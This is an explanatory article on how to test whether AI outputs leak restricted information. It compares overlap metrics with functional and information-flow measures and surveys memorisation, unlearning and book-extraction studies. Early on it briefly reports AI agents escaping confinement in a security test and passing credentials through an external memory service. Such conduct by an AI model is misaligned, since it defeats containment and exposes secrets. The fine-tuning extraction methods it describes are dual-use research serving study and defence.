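# How to tell whether an AI output passes on restricted information: tests of wording and tests of use

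## What it means for an AI output to pass on restricted information

Restricted information is information that a given recipient should not get under a law, a contract or a safety policy. Examples include patient records, unpublished price formulas, proprietary code and nuclear weapon designs. A language model, an AI system that writes text and code in response to prompts, can pass on such information in its output. Searching the output for copied sentences will not always show whether this has happened, because a model can reveal a secret in new words, or repeat most of a secret document but get the one important figure wrong.

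Every case involves a source, a model and a recipient. The source is the document, code, data or body of knowledge that holds the restricted information. The model produces the output, and the recipient is the person, organisation or other AI model that receives it. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of model-to-model transfer from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their confinement during an internal security test. Some of them left notes in an external memory service, agents working on other tasks found the notes, and exposed login credentials passed from one agent to another.

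There are two kinds of test for such cases. One compares the wording of the output with that of the source. The other checks whether the output lets its recipient make the same decisions, do the same things or save the same costs as the source would have.

### Three routes into an output

Restricted material can enter a model during training, when a developer adjusts the model to predict a large body of text and it becomes able to reproduce parts of that text. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained an open model further on 378,035 notes from small American family practices, then asked it to write notes about particular patients. The prompts contained only the patient's name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and practice, which an appointment reminder might show. Of the resulting notes, 95.9% contained at least one run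 of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) copied from that patient's records.

*Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that word-for-word reproduction of training data is an overstated threat, since developers usually train on vast collections and pass over each text only a few times, while exact recovery usually needs repetition. The medical result does not really contradict this, because Ronaghi and colleagues made three passes over their notes, and doctors habitually copy old notes into new ones, so the model saw much of the same text many times.

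A document can also be in the model's context, the text it works from while writing, such as the operator's standing instructions, an uploaded file or stored notes from earlier conversations. The owner often wants the model to use this material without revealing it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman (2026) gave each of five leading models a secret word, told it not to reveal the word, and asked for a story. The word never appeared. But a second model, given the word and two stories, picked the matching story up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, because the secret had influenced the topic, imagery and setting. The effect disappeared in short pieces such as jokes.

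The remaining route is fresh synthesis, in which the model assembles the restricted content from public facts without access to the source. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four American developers. Using plain questions and no tricks, the testers got every model to produce information that US arms-export rules would probably control in at least one category of weapons. Nobody built anything to check whether the information was correct.

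People did this long before AI. In the summer of 1951, the CIA commissioned a group at Yale to find out how much an outsider could learn about American forces from unclassified publications. Sherman Kent recounts in *The Yale Report* that the group spent 99 person-weeks on 627 pages, and he guessed after a quick look that about 90 percent was correct. The researchers identified the Navy's first air unit able to deliver an atomic weapon, a fact the Navy had classified as secret. Much of the rest was less impressive than it looked, because officials had released nearly all of it at one time or another.

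### One pricing rule and four outputs

Take a manufacturer whose confidential memo to its sales staff contains this sentence: "Customers ordering 400 units or more receive 18% off list price; all smaller orders receive 6% off." The list price, which is public, is $10 a unit. Customers see only the price for the quantity they ask about. Someone outside the company puts a question about its prices to an AI system, and the answer could take any of these forms:

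| Output | Content | Words shared with the memo | Use to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Customers ordering 900 units or more receive 18% off list price; all smaller orders receive 6% off." | 16 of 17 | Wrong for orders of 400 to 899 units |
| B | "Below four hundred pieces you pay 94 cents on the dollar; from there up, 82." | None | The whole rule |
| C | Quotes: 100 units, $940; 399 units, $3,750.60; 400 units, $3,280; 1,000 units, $8,200 | Next to none | The whole rule, after some arithmetic |
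| D | "Large orders earn discounts." | One | Nothing that buyers do not already know |

Textual overlap is the degree to which an output shares words or word sequences with the source. A scores very high and B scores about zero on any of the several formulas for measuring it. Functional similarity is the degree to which an output lets its recipient do or decide the same things the source would have. B is as good as the memo by that standard. C gives one rate for 100 and 399 units and another for 400 and 1,000, so it is also as good as the memo if the reader assumes that the discount changes only once.

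One way to measure functional similarity is to apply the output and the source to the same cases and count how often they agree. For ten orders, from 100 to 1,000 units in steps of 100, B gives the right price every time, while A gives it for five, the three smallest and the two largest. The choice of cases matters a good deal, and a functional score means little until someone has specified which decisions the recipient faces. A rival using output A to bid for a 1,000-unit contract would learn the manufacturer's true price of $8,200. For a 500-unit contract, the same rival would expect a price of $4,700, bid a little less, and lose to the manufacturer's true price of $4,100.

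Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, did the same kind of counting with software. They gave models the opening of a function from the training data, ran the original and the model's version on the same inputs, and recorded how often the results matched. For the largest model they studied, a comparison of wording missed 92.2% of the functions that behaved like the originals; these missed functions are the B cases. Of the functions that the wording test flagged, 66.9% did not behave like the originals, which makes them closer to A. The exact percentages depend on the researchers' cut-offs, but a badly chosen threshold is unlikely to explain errors this large in both directions.

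Ordinary prose shows the same split. In the medical study, 36% of the copied tokens were template text, such as "Negative for chest pain", that doctors' software inserts into many notes. Ronaghi and colleagues also counted a diagnosis as disclosed when the model revealed it through symptoms, medication or paraphrase, which a search for copied strings would miss.

### Where the content came from and what the recipient gains

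People often confuse two questions when they ask whether a model "leaked" something. The first, provenance, is whether an output's content came from the restricted source or whether the model, or a person, arrived at it independently. The second, functional transfer, is how much the output improves what a recipient can do or decide.

Suppose a buyer who needs 380 units gets a quote and pays $3,572. If she sees output B first, she instead orders 400 units for $3,280, saving $292 and getting 20 spare units. That saving is functional transfer. Output A doesn't help her, because 900 units would cost $7,380, so she still buys 380. Output A has provenance, since it came directly from the memo, but no functional transfer. Suppose instead that the model had no access to the memo and worked out the rule from prices that customers posted on a trade forum. The buyer would save the same $292, but none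 of the information would have come from the restricted source.

A real case of transfer without provenance took place at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory between 1964 and 1967. The laboratory had three young physicists design a nuclear weapon from unclassified literature, and the National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has released of the record. The physicists had to avoid classified material. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that its members' facial expressions would not reveal whether the work was on the right track. They finished with a plutonium implosion design. One of them recalled that the project's editor, a veteran weapons designer, said afterwards that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. The physicists may not have been perfectly isolated. Their report has a section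 on possible security leaks at the laboratory and in the open literature, but government reviewers have blacked out its substance.

It can also be hard to tell from wording alone where an output came from, because a match can come from the source itself, from a similar text, or from a pattern that is easy to predict. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could supply exactly from the first. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. When they also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Most of the passages that models still completed either had near-duplicates or shorter fragments left in the data, or followed a pattern, such as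 counting, that any competent model could continue.

A better way to tell where an output came from is to compare a model that had the source with one that did not. Meeus and colleagues compared each model with an earlier version or a sister model that had less exposure to the code in question. They counted a function as memorised only if the more exposed model reproduced its behaviour and the other did not. Ronaghi and colleagues instead used one model and compared patients in its training data with similar patients outside it. They scored how well the model's notes separated patients who had a diagnosis from patients who did not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the prompt held only public details such as age and occupation, the scores for the two groups were about the same, so the model was inferring what it got right from the prompt. When the prompt also included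 appointment details, the score was on average 0.223 higher across six diagnoses for patients in the training data, a difference due to the records themselves.

### Why a functional test needs a baseline

The baseline is what the recipient could have done or decided without the output. The buyer's $292 is the difference between two bills, so it can't be calculated unless the first bill is known. The baseline also depends on the recipient. A customer who kept last year's invoices for 399 and 400 units already knows enough to order 400, so output B transfers nothing to that customer, even though it is functionally identical to the memo. Output D is entirely true and supported by the memo, but it transfers nothing to the buyer because it doesn't change what she can do or decide.

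*Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) measured how much a missing baseline can mislead an evaluator. The study used 128 questions that a competitor might ask about sixteen invented companies, each with a private truth and a public record, which produced 1,842 answers to score. Someone who read nothing and always gave the most common answer would get 479 right, or 26%. Many of these easy points come from questions such as whether the company is about to be acquired, where the true answer is usually no and companies do not publish it. An evaluator who only counted correct answers would therefore report hundreds of exposed secrets when the record had exposed none.

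Al Ameen separates the parts of such a score with a short equation:

correct answers = (share of questions the record answers × share of those the reader gets right) + lucky guesses

Each term is a fraction of all the questions. Only the share of questions that the record answers measures how much the record gives away. The other terms reflect the reader's skill and willingness to guess, so a cautious reader who gives no answer when the record doesn't contain one will score worse than a reader who guesses. The same problem arises when an evaluator shows an AI output to a person or a model and checks how many secrets they can then name.

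Comparing what the recipient does with the output to what they would have done without it tests whether the output is useful to them. Testing whether the output came from the source requires a different comparison, with what the model would have written had it not seen the source. If models with and without access to the memo both write output D, the memo was probably not needed to produce it. Output D is useless to the buyer because of what she already knows.

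### What each restriction protects

Which test fits depends on the interest behind the restriction. The Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, an instruction for American juries, states that "only the expression of an idea or fact can be copyrighted". Overlap in wording is therefore a major consideration under copyright. A copyright owner might object to output A but would have no grounds to object to B, which uses the rule without copying its wording.

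Trade-secret law protects secrecy, so it ranks the same outputs differently. Under the US statute, as published by GovInfo, the information must draw economic value from not being generally known and not being "readily ascertainable through proper means" by others who could profit from it. This definition includes a baseline of what others know or could readily find out, so B and C can qualify but D cannot. Provenance also matters, because the offense is acquiring the secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without consent. A rival who honestly worked the rule out from published prices would have a good defense.

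Privacy law protects people largely regardless of how information about them is worded. The European Union's data protection regulation covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". KC and colleagues go further and argue, following the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, that information should move only in ways that suit the setting in which a person shared it. They imagine a cancer survivor whose national law lets her keep a past diagnosis from insurers. She tells a chatbot she fears the cancer will return, and later asks it to help with an insurance form. The chatbot fills in the form using what it remembers. It leaves out the word "cancer" but mentions that she goes to hospital for routine check-ups and once stopped work for health reasons. These details lead the insurer's software to rate her a higher risk, even though the form repeats no sentence from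 the earlier conversation.

Restrictions on information about dangerous biology protect public safety, so the test is whether an output enables someone to make or release something harmful. A working protocol that a model assembles from textbooks is as dangerous as one from a restricted file. The source therefore hardly matters, and the test has to compare what people can do with the model's help and without it.

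National-security rules are broadly similar. According to Just Security, the US export definitions depend on whether information is necessary for designing, producing or operating a controlled item, regardless of whether an engineer or an AI model produced it. The rules make exceptions for published information, but a model's private answer to one user does not count as published merely because the public can use the model. The law is stricter for nuclear weapons. The Livermore physicists used only open literature, but their work was secret from the moment they created it, under the doctrine that such designs are "born classified".

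## Overlap in wording: how it is measured and when it is the right test

A program can compare the wording of an output and a source in a fraction of a second, using only the two texts and no information about the recipient. Developers therefore tend to try this first when they want to know whether a model has repeated a restricted document. There are many ways to count shared wording, though, and they do not all detect the same leaks.

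### Seven measures and the pricing memo

The pricing memo from the previous section is a convenient test case. It has 17 words, as does Output A, the copy with the wrong threshold. Output B, which states the true rule in new words, has 15.

The simplest measure, exact match, is 1 if two texts are identical and 0 if they are not. It suits short answers such as names and dates. It is too strict for anything longer, because one changed digit gives output A a score of 0.

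The longest common substring is the longest unbroken run of text that appears in both texts. Output A shares the memo's last 14 words, from "units" to the end. Long shared runs are good evidence of copying because people rarely produce them by chance. The 30-token runs in the study of medical notes are an example.

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Measured in words, the distance from the memo to A is 1 (one substitution), and the distance from the memo to B is 17 (15 substitutions and 2 deletions). Dividing the distance by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score of 0.94 for A and 0 for B.

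Jaccard similarity ignores word order. It treats each text as a set of distinct words:

Jaccard = number of words in both sets ÷ number of words in either set

The memo and output A each have 15 distinct words, since "receive" and "off" occur twice, and they share 14. The score is 14/16, or 0.88. A copy of the memo with its words scrambled into nonsense would score 1, so people often compare sets of short word sequences instead of single words.

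BLEU, which comes from research on machine translation, counts sequences of one to four words. For each length n, p_n is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the source. Then:

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

b is a penalty for short outputs. It equals 1 when the output is at least as long as the source, and e^(1 − source length ÷ output length) otherwise. For output A the four shares are 16/17, 14/16, 12/15 and 11/14, because the wrong number prevents a match for one word, two pairs, three triples and three sequences of four. Their product is 0.518, and the fourth root of that is 0.85. Output B has no matching words, so its score is 0.

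ROUGE began as a way to grade automatic summaries. Its most common version, ROUGE-L, uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. *MMUnlearner* (2025) gives the usual formulas:

recall = LCS ÷ source length

precision = LCS ÷ output length

F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

Output A keeps 16 of the 17 words in order, so precision, recall and F1 are all 16/17, or 0.94. The choice between them matters when the output and the memo differ in length. If a model included the whole memo in a 170-word answer, recall would be 1, precision 0.1 and F1 0.18. Recall is safer for detecting leaks because padding the answer doesn't lower it.

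| Measure | Output A (wrong rule) | Output B (true rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Longest common substring | 14 words | 0 words |
| Edit similarity | 0.94 | 0 |
| Jaccard | 0.88 | 0 |
| BLEU | 0.85 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.94 | 0 |

If the worry is that a rival will learn the discount rule, every measure here misses B, and all but exact match wrongly flag A. Moving the cut-off does not help, because B scores 0 on every measure and a cut-off low enough to flag it would flag every text.

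The seventh measure tries to get past wording. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers (a vector), and its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Some evaluations, including *GRACE* (2026), count negative scores as 0.

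Embeddings can detect paraphrase. *SAUL* (2026) used a GPT model to reword 1,017 questions. Compared with the originals, the new versions averaged 0.205 on BLEU and 0.499 on ROUGE-L, but 0.929 on cosine similarity. An embedding model would therefore probably rate output B as fairly close to the memo. It would almost certainly rate output A as closer still, because changing one number hardly alters what a sentence is about. Embeddings reduce the misses but not the false alarms, and they may add new ones, since an innocent leaflet about bulk discounts covers the same topic as the memo.

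### Machine unlearning and the MUSE benchmark

These weaknesses have caused trouble in machine unlearning, which tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. A person might demand this under European privacy law, or a publisher for its books. Retraining the model from scratch without the data would achieve this exactly, but it costs too much. Researchers use cheaper adjustments instead, then have to test whether the model still gives the content away.

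Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, built a widely used benchmark for this from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. They score two kinds of memory separately. For verbatim memorization, they give the model the opening of a passage and compare its continuation with the real one. For knowledge memorization, they ask it questions about the passage, which GPT-4 wrote, and compare its answers with the correct ones:

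verbatim score = average ROUGE-L F1 (model's continuation, real continuation)

knowledge score = average ROUGE (model's answer, correct answer)

It makes sense to separate the two scores, because a novelist may care mainly about the first, while a patient whose records went into a medical model would care a great deal about the second. But the scores differ only in the prompt. Both use ROUGE, so the knowledge score still measures wording.

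One of the benchmark's questions, about a Scottish member of parliament's new post, shows how this can go wrong. The correct answer is "The SNP's new treasurer". By ROUGE-L F1, the wrong answer "The SNP's new leader" would score 0.75, making the model appear to remember, while "Party treasurer", which is also correct, would score 0.33, making it appear to have largely forgotten. *Replay What Matters* (2026) still uses ROUGE for both scores.

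Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, published a compact demonstration. Their reference sentence is "The capital of France is Paris."

| Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | Yes | 0.50 |
| Of France, Paris is the capital. | Yes | 0.17 |
| The capital of France is Marseille. | No | 0.83 |

Part of the gap comes from the software, which seems to have treated "The" and "the" as different words and failed to ignore a comma. Ignoring capitals and punctuation would raise the two correct answers to 0.67 and 0.50, but the wrong answer would still score highest. Synonyms can also make correct short answers score too low. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes a model that answers "soccer" where the reference is "association football", which exact match and ROUGE-L both count as a complete failure.

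A ROUGE score of zero is also the wrong target, because aiming for it rewards models that refuse to answer. In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. They trained models that never saw the authors in question, and these models still scored between 0.37 and 0.40 on ROUGE-L because they answered in full sentences of the expected form and reused words from the question. One unlearning method brought a model down to 0.14, largely because it had taught the model to refuse. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* also objects that a blanket refusal pushes ROUGE towards zero, while a model that had never seen the data might give a sensible, partly correct answer.

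*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different measures distinguish 30 models that had learned a set of facts from 30 that had not. Each measure's result is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ROUGE achieved 0.79. The truth ratio, which compares the probability a model gives to false versions of an answer with the probability it gives to a correct paraphrase, had the best result at 0.95.

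Extraction strength also performed well, at 0.92. It depends on how much of an answer the evaluator must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. It is also a wording measure, and a strict one, so the result shows that wording measures can detect knowledge but work much better when the evaluator can experiment on the model. Someone who has only a finished output, as in most leak investigations, can't calculate extraction strength or the truth ratio.

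### What researchers use instead of ROUGE

Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for measures of overlap. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the measures of remaining knowledge into ten categories. Some researchers add an entailment score, as in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), where a second model checks whether the answer and the reference agree on the facts. Recent work most often uses a language model as a judge. The judge receives the question, the correct answer and the tested model's output, and decides whether the output contains the information.

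Singh and colleagues tested such a judge on 360 answers with six human evaluators, who nearly always accepted its verdicts. But the evaluators saw each verdict before giving their own opinion, which may have made them more likely to agree. Rezaei and colleagues had their judge choose which of several candidate answers an output most resembled. In a manual check of 200 choices, the judge agreed with a human 96% of the time.

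Judges can also grade leaks more finely. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) split each correct answer into single facts and had a judge mark each one as not disclosed, partly disclosed or fully disclosed. The judge's agreement with a human on full disclosures had a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge reported slightly fewer full disclosures than the human. It also counted facts as disclosed when the model answered in the wrong language, which word matching would usually miss.

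Changing the judge may matter less than changing the questions. Singh and colleagues reworded each question several ways, sometimes put unrelated questions in front of it, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time. Their results for one common method, which trains a model to give the unwanted text a lower probability, allow a rough comparison:

- The average ROUGE score on the original questions was 22.3 out of 100.
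- The judge found 24.4% of the answers to the original questions correct.
- When any wording of a question could count, the figure rose to 50.4%.

Most of the hidden knowledge came out through persistence and not through better grading. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) adopts the same worst-case rule.

There is also evidence in ROUGE's favour. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.924 between ROUGE-L and a judge's leakage scores across 1,280 answers to adversarial questions. ROUGE may therefore be a good substitute for the judge when comparing average results on short factual answers. The correlation is less reassuring when checking individual outputs, because the judge scored some answers with little shared wording as serious leaks. Someone trying to get a secret past a filter would aim for answers of this kind.

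### Why copyright is different

Because copyright protects expression and not ideas, output A is no longer a false alarm there, even though its rule is wrong. (A single sentence about discounts may be too slight to qualify for protection, but the same reasoning applies to a copied page or chapter.)

People read books to use what is in them, and copyright law allows this, so a functional test of infringement would forbid far too much. Suppose a model has read a manual on rebuilding an engine and explains the whole procedure in its own words. A mechanic could now do everything the manual would have enabled him to do. If a court treated the explanation as infringement, the manual's author would control the repair itself, not just one description of it. Likewise, a newspaper could stop its rivals from reporting any fact it had published first.

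Matching words alone do not determine whether a text infringes copyright. Copyright does not protect stock phrases or bare facts, and the law permits some copying, such as quotation and parody. A writer can also infringe without copying a sentence, which lawyers call non-literal copying. For example, a novel that followed another novel scene by scene, with the same characters under new names, would score near zero on ROUGE, but its author might still be sued.

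Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, propose a framework called PSALM for measuring stylistic appropriation under European Union law. It breaks the comparison of two texts into many small tasks. In one, a judge model compares vocabulary, word length and formality, ignoring what the texts are about, and grades their similarity on a five-point scale. Other tasks cover narrative voice, characters, plot, scenes and the invented world. The framework combines the grades into scores, and separate evaluators consider whether an exception such as parody applies or whether the shared elements are standard for the genre.

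They tested the framework on Llama 3.2 models and translated historical Dutch literature. Training on the books made the models' writing more similar to them in every respect relevant to infringement under the framework. Unlearning then greatly reduced the similarity but left traces of it. The models' writing had also shown some similarity to the books before this training, so a high score alone does not establish copying.

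The legal basis is also open to argument. Scharrenberg and Sun read EU law as covering stylistic choices, but lawyers generally think others are free to imitate an author's style, though not to copy the particular text written in it. A court might accept the plot and character scores as relevant but give the style scores little weight. Scharrenberg and Sun say that legal experts still need to check how the scores relate to infringement.

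### Comparing whole bodies of work

All of these methods compare one output with one source. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that a single pair is the wrong unit for judging a generative model, because the model can produce endless works and a few pairs might be similar or dissimilar by chance. They propose comparing a sample of the model's works with a sample of existing ones to test whether both could have come from the same process.

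The procedure starts by converting every work into an embedding. It then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which in its squared form is:

MMD² = average similarity within group X + average similarity within group Y − 2 × average similarity between X and Y

If the groups are alike, works resemble members of the other group as much as members of their own, and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a larger value could be due to chance, the analyst repeatedly shuffles all the works into two random groups and counts how often these differ as much as the real ones. If that almost never happens, the two processes are statistically distinct.

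Mukherjee and Chang tested the method on handwritten digits, patent abstracts and AI-generated art. It often needed only 5 to 10 images or 7 to 20 texts per group. It reliably separated AI art from human art, although people in an earlier study told the two apart only about 58% of the time. Mukherjee and Chang take this as evidence that image models do more than reproduce their training data.

That conclusion is reasonable for typical output, but it offers little help to someone whose work a model has copied. A model that reproduced one protected painting in every thousand images would still have a distinct body of work, and Mukherjee and Chang accept that rare memorization is possible. Being distinct is also weaker than being original. A machine that copied paintings faithfully but tinted each one green might pass the test. The method is better suited to disputes over whether a body of work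 is new enough to deserve protection than to disputes over whether a particular output infringes.

### Recovering text from 81 copyrighted books

AI companies have told courts and regulators that their models do not contain copies of their training data. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used tests of wording to check this claim, with 81 books by 47 contemporary authors and three leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1.

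They cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise the plot of each one. They then fine-tuned the models, training them further on a small set of summaries paired with the original excerpts, so that the models learned to expand summaries into full text. Finally, they gave the models summaries from books left out of the fine-tuning and collected 100 attempts at each excerpt. These prompts described what happened in the excerpt but did not include its text.

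The main score is the percentage of a book's words that fall inside a run of at least five words that also appears in one of the model's attempts. Before scoring, the researchers removed phrases that were already in the summary.

GPT-4o without the fine-tuning averaged 7.4%, and its longest copied run was 26 words. After fine-tuning, the averages across the three models were:

| Fine-tuning material | Books tested | Average share of book recovered |
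|---|---|---|
| Other books by the same author | 30 | 35.2% |
| Only novels by Haruki Murakami | 51, by other authors | 48.5% |

Fine-tuning on Murakami's novels brought out text by dozens of unrelated authors, so the models were not just learning a writer's style from the fine-tuning examples. The two rows cover different books, so they do not show that fine-tuning on Murakami works better than fine-tuning on an author's own books. The longest matching run exceeded 460 words. For Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, GPT-4o's attempts covered 91.9% of the book, and runs of more than 50 words alone covered 68.9%.

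A control experiment on *The Handmaid's Tale* helps explain where the text came from. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on real books, which were probably in the models' original training data, restores access to other text from that data.

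Results for an open model, Llama-3.1-405B, support the same conclusion. Before its developer trained it to act as an assistant, the model reproduced up to 92% of a book. That training cut the share it reproduced to between 10.5% and 24.5%. Fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%, so the assistant training had evidently made the text harder to extract without removing it.

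The headline percentages include many short runs. In the Murakami experiment, 76.6% of the recovered words belonged to runs of only five to nine words, and 5.6% belonged to runs of 50 or more. For an average book, roughly 3% of the text was recovered in these long runs. Short runs can arise by chance, especially over 100 attempts, but the low scores of the unmodified model suggest that chance explains only a small part of them. The score also pools all the attempts, and a reader without the book would not know which fragments to keep. It therefore measures what a model holds much better than what a user would get from one answer. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) describes models fine-tuned to imitate particular authors. These models repeated little of those authors' text, and the researchers replaced the occasional copied output with a fresh attempt.

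The study is strong evidence that the models store a good deal of wording from these books, because nobody could guess 460 consecutive words of a novel from a plot summary. It is less certain where the developers got the books. Of the 81 titles, 80 appear in known pirate collections, and exact searches of two huge web archives failed to find about 90% of the recovered runs longer than 150 words. But searches that ignored capitals and punctuation failed to find only about 13% of those runs, so the models could have picked up much of the text from ordinary web pages.

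Courts disagree on whether a model contains copies of the works it learned from. According to Liu and colleagues, the High Court in London rejected a claim against the image company Stability AI in 2025 because its model did not store the pictures it had learned from. Scharrenberg and Sun report that a Munich court ruled that memorised song lyrics are a reproduction even if they exist only as probabilities inside a model.

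In the United States, the argument depends more on outputs. Tishler (2026), in *Verbatim Recall In LLMs*, quotes two 2025 rulings that favoured Anthropic and Meta partly because nobody had shown their models giving users substantial amounts of the plaintiffs' text. The new results weaken that premise, although neither company's model was among the three that produced the main figures. A defendant could also answer that ordinary users do not fine-tune a model and sample it 100 times. Liu and colleagues reply that commercial writing tools are normally used to expand summaries, so a customer could unintentionally trigger the same copying. Tishler sees a similar risk for trade secrets in training data, but the experiments covered only published books, many of them very popular. The models tended to reproduce more of the more popular books, so a confidential memo that appeared once in the training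 data would probably be much harder to recover.

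## Measuring transfer by the decisions an output improves

The $292 that output B saved the buyer measures functional transfer for one recipient with one aim. Researchers in quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, measure how much of a secret a system reveals by how much better a recipient can act after seeing its output.

### The prior, the channel and the gain function

*An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (Américo, Alvim and McIver, 2018) sets out the standard definitions, which a simplified version of the pricing memo can illustrate. Suppose a buyer knows the whole rule except the order size at which the bigger discount starts. She thinks this threshold is 200, 400, 600 or 800 units, each with probability 1/4. These probabilities are the prior, written π, which describes what she knows at the baseline.

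The channel, C, is a table giving the probability C(x,y) that the system produces output y when the secret is x. Suppose two AI systems have read the memo. One gives an exact answer, which names the threshold, and the other gives a coarse answer, which reveals only whether the threshold is above 500. Both systems' tables contain only 0s and 1s, but a system that sometimes refuses or makes mistakes would have fractions in its table. The wording of an output only labels a column, so a faithful paraphrase or translation doesn't change the leakage.

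The gain function, g(w,x), scores each action w that the recipient might take against each possible secret x. Vulnerability is the best score she can expect:

vulnerability before = max over w of Σₓ π(x) g(w,x)

vulnerability after = Σ_y max over w of Σₓ π(x) C(x,y) g(w,x)

In the second formula, she picks the best action for each output separately, and the sum averages the results. Leakage is either the difference between the two vulnerabilities or their ratio. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio gives leakage in bits.

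The simplest gain function gives 1 point for naming the threshold correctly and 0 otherwise. The exact answer raises the expected score from 1/4 to 1, a ratio of 4, or 2 bits. The coarse answer raises it to 1/2, which is 1 bit. Other aims give different results:

| Recipient's aim | No output | Coarse answer | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the threshold in one try | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Name it in two tries | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
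| Say whether an order of 500 gets the discount | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Say whether an order of 250 gets the discount | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 |

The coarse answer is as useful as the whole secret to a buyer who only needs to know about an order of 500. It doesn't help a buyer interested in 250 units, because she would guess "no discount" either way. The row with two tries uses a gain function from *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016), which describes several for recipients who can make repeated or partial guesses.

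Scores can also be in money. Suppose the buyer who needs at least 380 units must commit to an order before seeing any quote. She will pay $8.20 a unit if her order reaches the threshold and $9.40 if it does not. Only two order sizes are worth considering, and the gain function is the table of her bills with a minus sign in front of each:

| Order | Threshold 200 | Threshold 400 | Threshold 600 or 800 |
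|---|---|---|---|
| 380 units | $3,116 | $3,572 | $3,572 |
| 400 units | $3,280 | $3,280 | $3,760 |

Without any output, she orders 380 units and expects to pay $3,458 on average. The exact answer changes her order only when the threshold is 400, which happens one time in four. It then saves her $292, so it is worth $73 on average. With the coarse answer, she orders 400 units whenever the threshold is below 500, which lowers her average bill by $32.

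For money, the difference is a better measure than the ratio, because the ratio depends on the zero point the analyst chooses. If her score is the amount left from a budget, the exact answer multiplies it by 1.24 when the budget is $3,760 and by 1.01 when it is $10,000. The difference is $73 in both cases. For passwords, the ratio is often more useful. An output that raises a thief's chance of guessing the password from one in a billion to one in a thousand is serious, but the difference is less than 0.001. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, prefer ratios for this reason. Choosing between the difference and the ratio does not affect which of two outputs counts as leakier for a given prior and aim.

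Issa and colleagues also repeat an example that shows why the recipient's aim matters. One system reveals a 64-bit key completely one time in eight and otherwise reveals almost nothing. Another always reveals the first nine bits. Mutual information, the traditional measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, is about 8.2 bits for the first system and 9 for the second, so by that measure the second leaks more. But a thief who needs the whole key has at least a one-in-eight chance of guessing it with the first system, and about one in 36 quadrillion with the second.

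All these calculations assume that the recipient knows the channel and reasons perfectly. Output A gave the threshold as 900 when it was 400. If the system always adds 500 to the true number, a recipient who knows this can subtract 500 and recover the threshold, but if the system picks the number at random, the recipient learns nothing. A real buyer who believed the number would do worse than with no output at all. The calculations miss this harm because a perfect reasoner ignores useless outputs, which means average leakage can never be negative. Only a trial with real recipients would detect it.

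### Blackwell's theorem

Sometimes one output is at least as useful as another whatever the recipient wants. The statistician David Blackwell worked out exactly when this happens in the early 1950s. Américo and colleagues give the version for information flow, where C₁ and C₂ are the channels of the two outputs:

Channel C₁ is at least as useful as channel C₂ for every prior and every gain function if and only if C₂ = C₁D for some channel D.

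D is a procedure that turns the first output into the second without using the secret. It may include random steps, such as a coin toss.

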